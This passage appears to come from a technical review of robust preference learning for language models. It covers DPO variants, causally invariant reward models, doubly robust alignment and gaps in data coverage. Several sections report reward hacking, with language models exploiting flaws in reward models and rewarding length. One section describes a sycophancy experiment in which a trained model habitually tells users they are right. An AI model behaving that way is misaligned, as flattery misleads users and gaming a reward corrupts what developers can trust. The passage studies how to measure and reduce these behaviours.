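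KLDPO is more suitable if the unusual comparisons are minority opinions, and Dr. DPO if they are mistakes. It is impossible to tell which they are from the log alone if each pair has one label and nobody recorded who gave it.

Wu and colleagues also argue that ordinary DPO is a form of distributionally robust optimization, because it searches for a policy within a certain distance of the reference policy. This connection is closer to an analogy than an equivalence. The mathematics is similar, but DPO chooses the distribution to raise the reward, whereas robust optimization assumes an opponent chooses it to lower the reward.

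Robust training may also need more data than ordinary DPO. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues consider policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from a normalizing term. They prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. By these bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as much data rather than four. They leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap. The proof also requires good coverage of the features under every distribution in the uncertainty set.

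In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favored text expressing fear, then scored it by preferences that increasingly favored anger. DPO did best when the preferences had hardly changed, but both robust methods did better after larger changes. They also trained Llama models with up to eight billion parameters and tested them on a public leaderboard. For the largest model, KLDPO scored 0.72 to 0.75 on following instructions, compared with 0.62 for DPO, and 0.22 to 0.24 on mathematics, compared with 0.03 for DPO. It did worse on multistep reasoning, scoring 0.34 to 0.36 compared with DPO's 0.44. The leaderboard measures skills, so these gains are not direct evidence of robustness to a change in preferences. The preferences in all of these experiments came from reward models and classifiers.

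Later work treats the possible changes separately. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation set to guard against a different mix of prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that only the preferences need protection, because more data reduce the uncertainty about prompts and responses but not the noise in human judgments. On this argument, the radius for preferences should not shrink as the log grows.

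*TPO* (2026) covers changes in labels, prompts and the mix of groups together. For labels, its worst case adds a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the margin M. If an opponent can flip each label with probability 0.1, for example, the loss for a positive margin becomes −log σ(M) + 0.1M. This loss is smallest when the model gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning. The ordinary DPO loss always falls as M grows, which can push the rejected response's probability toward zero.

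### When people reward the wrong feature

If annotators tend to prefer long responses, a model trained on their comparisons learns to write long responses. This differs from the hidden confounding in the clinic, because nothing unrecorded influences the choice of action when the reference policy draws both responses at random for a given prompt. Length itself affects the label, so even a perfect estimate of the response's effect on the label would include the bias. Removing the bias therefore requires someone to decide which causes of approval should count.

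In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask the developer to name an irrelevant factor, such as length, and then require *counterfactual invariance*, which means that the reward would have been the same if that factor had been different and everything unrelated to it had stayed the same. The log doesn't contain the alternative versions of each response, so they enforce a weaker condition, that the distribution of rewards is the same for responses of every length. In practice, they sort responses into groups by length and penalize differences between the groups' reward distributions.

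Equal reward distributions across lengths don't guarantee invariance. Suppose a reward model scores long answers 1 and short answers 0 on half of the prompts, and does the reverse on the other half. The overall distribution is the same for both lengths, although length determines the score on every prompt. The method can also penalize a good reward model. If careful writers produce both longer and more accurate responses, a reward for accuracy alone will be higher on average for long responses, and the penalty will distort it. A second version of the method compares the distributions separately among preferred and rejected responses, which allows some association between length and reward.

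The largest reported effect is on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to the preferred response in 80% of comparisons and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They trained Llama-3 8B with different reward models and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 responses were sycophantic for 93% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the basic causal version and 20% with the version that separates preferred and rejected responses.

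This measure can exaggerate the improvement. If each response had an independent 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 responses would contain it for only about 22% of prompts. The answer the user suggested in these prompts was also correct, so the test measures whether training removed a habitual phrase more than whether it made the model more truthful.

Results on classifying reviews as positive or negative were mixed. In the training data, every positive review mentioned a particular topic. On Yelp reviews that mentioned price, the version that separates preferred and rejected responses cut the measured bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. On film reviews that mentioned the chosen topics, it lowered average accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the basic version raised it to 88%.

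With text, unlike with patients, a developer can ask a language model to rewrite a response and change one feature. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on pairs of responses that differ in a feature that should matter, such as factuality, and on pairs labeled as ties that differ mainly in features that shouldn't. A language model lists the features that matter, so nobody has to name the irrelevant ones. The rewrites only approximate counterfactuals, because changing one feature may alter others.

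*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead measures how well a response matches the intention behind its prompt, by trying to predict the prompt from the response. Training a nine-billion-parameter reward model with this score raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, by 3.6%. Averaging several reward models is simpler, but *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that it does not fully prevent language models from exploiting flaws in the reward. If all the reward models learn from the same biased labels, they can all make the same mistakes, as can models fitted to a clinic log that omits severity.

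### Doubly robust comparisons

RLHF depends on an accurate reward model, and DPO depends on knowing the reference policy. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, combine the two sources of information with the doubly robust method from causal inference. They estimate how often a policy's responses would beat the reference policy's. For a logged comparison of y₁ and y₂, let c be 1 if y₁ won and 0 otherwise, let ĝ(y, y′) be the estimated probability that y beats y′, and let w₁ and w₂ be the estimated ratios π/π_ref for the two responses. The estimate is the average over the log of

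½ · E[ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)] + ½ · (w₁ − w₂) · (c − ĝ(y₁, y₂))

where the expectation is over new responses y from the policy π. This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator for a single decision, except that each comparison counts once from each response's point of view.

In the DRPO paper's bounds, an error in the reward model directly increases RLHF's shortfall, and an error in the reference policy does the same for DPO. For DRPO, only the product of the two errors matters, as in the earlier doubly robust estimates. DRPO's guarantee doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but unlike χPO's, it requires the logged data to cover every candidate policy.

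The weights can also become extreme because a response consists of many tokens (words or parts of words). If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the response's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. DRPO therefore caps the weights, which adds some bias.

Xu, Ye and colleagues tested the double robustness on generated film reviews, where they knew the correct answer. The error barely fell after 800 comparisons when the preference model was useless and the reference policy was wrong, but it became much smaller when either one was correct.

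On TL;DR, where the assumed reference policy was somewhat wrong, GPT-4o rated DRPO's summaries above those of seven DPO variants in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons (72.5% against Dr. DPO). On a dataset of conversations, one version of DRPO did best and another did about as well as DPO. In a test with unfamiliar instructions, DRPO did about as well as Dr. DPO and two other variants designed for noisy labels. These comparisons covered nine methods but not χPO or KLDPO, so they don't establish which approach is best.

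### Where the correspondence breaks

A developer who generated the responses knows the behavior policy exactly, whereas the policy behind medical records is rarely known exactly. But public datasets often mix responses from several models. If the original model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues estimate the reference policy by fitting a model to the preferred responses. This reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the original model, but the fitted model approximates the distribution of preferred responses rather than all the responses the original model wrote. For example, if the original model wrote A and B equally often and A is preferred to B in 90% of their comparisons, 70% of the preferred responses are A.

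Comparisons also contain less information than rewards. They don't show how good a response is on an absolute scale, and people's preferences may form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No reward function can represent such a cycle, so the usual aim is then to find a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering one such policy isn't enough. In their counterexample, the policy's concentrability coefficient is at most 2, yet no algorithm can guarantee a small error, however many comparisons it has. To know that a policy is unbeaten, we also need data on the rivals that might beat it. A version of χPO still works if, for every policy, the log covers a rival that is nearly the best against it.

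Finally, a developer can usually generate new responses and pay people, or ask another model, to compare them. Huang and colleagues note that such online feedback reduces overoptimization, though collecting it can be too expensive or impractical. The new comparisons can fill the gaps in coverage that χPO guards against, just as more trials of action B would have corrected its inflated estimate. But if the new annotators also prefer long answers, more comparisons will reduce the uncertainty in the reward model's estimates without removing their bias toward length.
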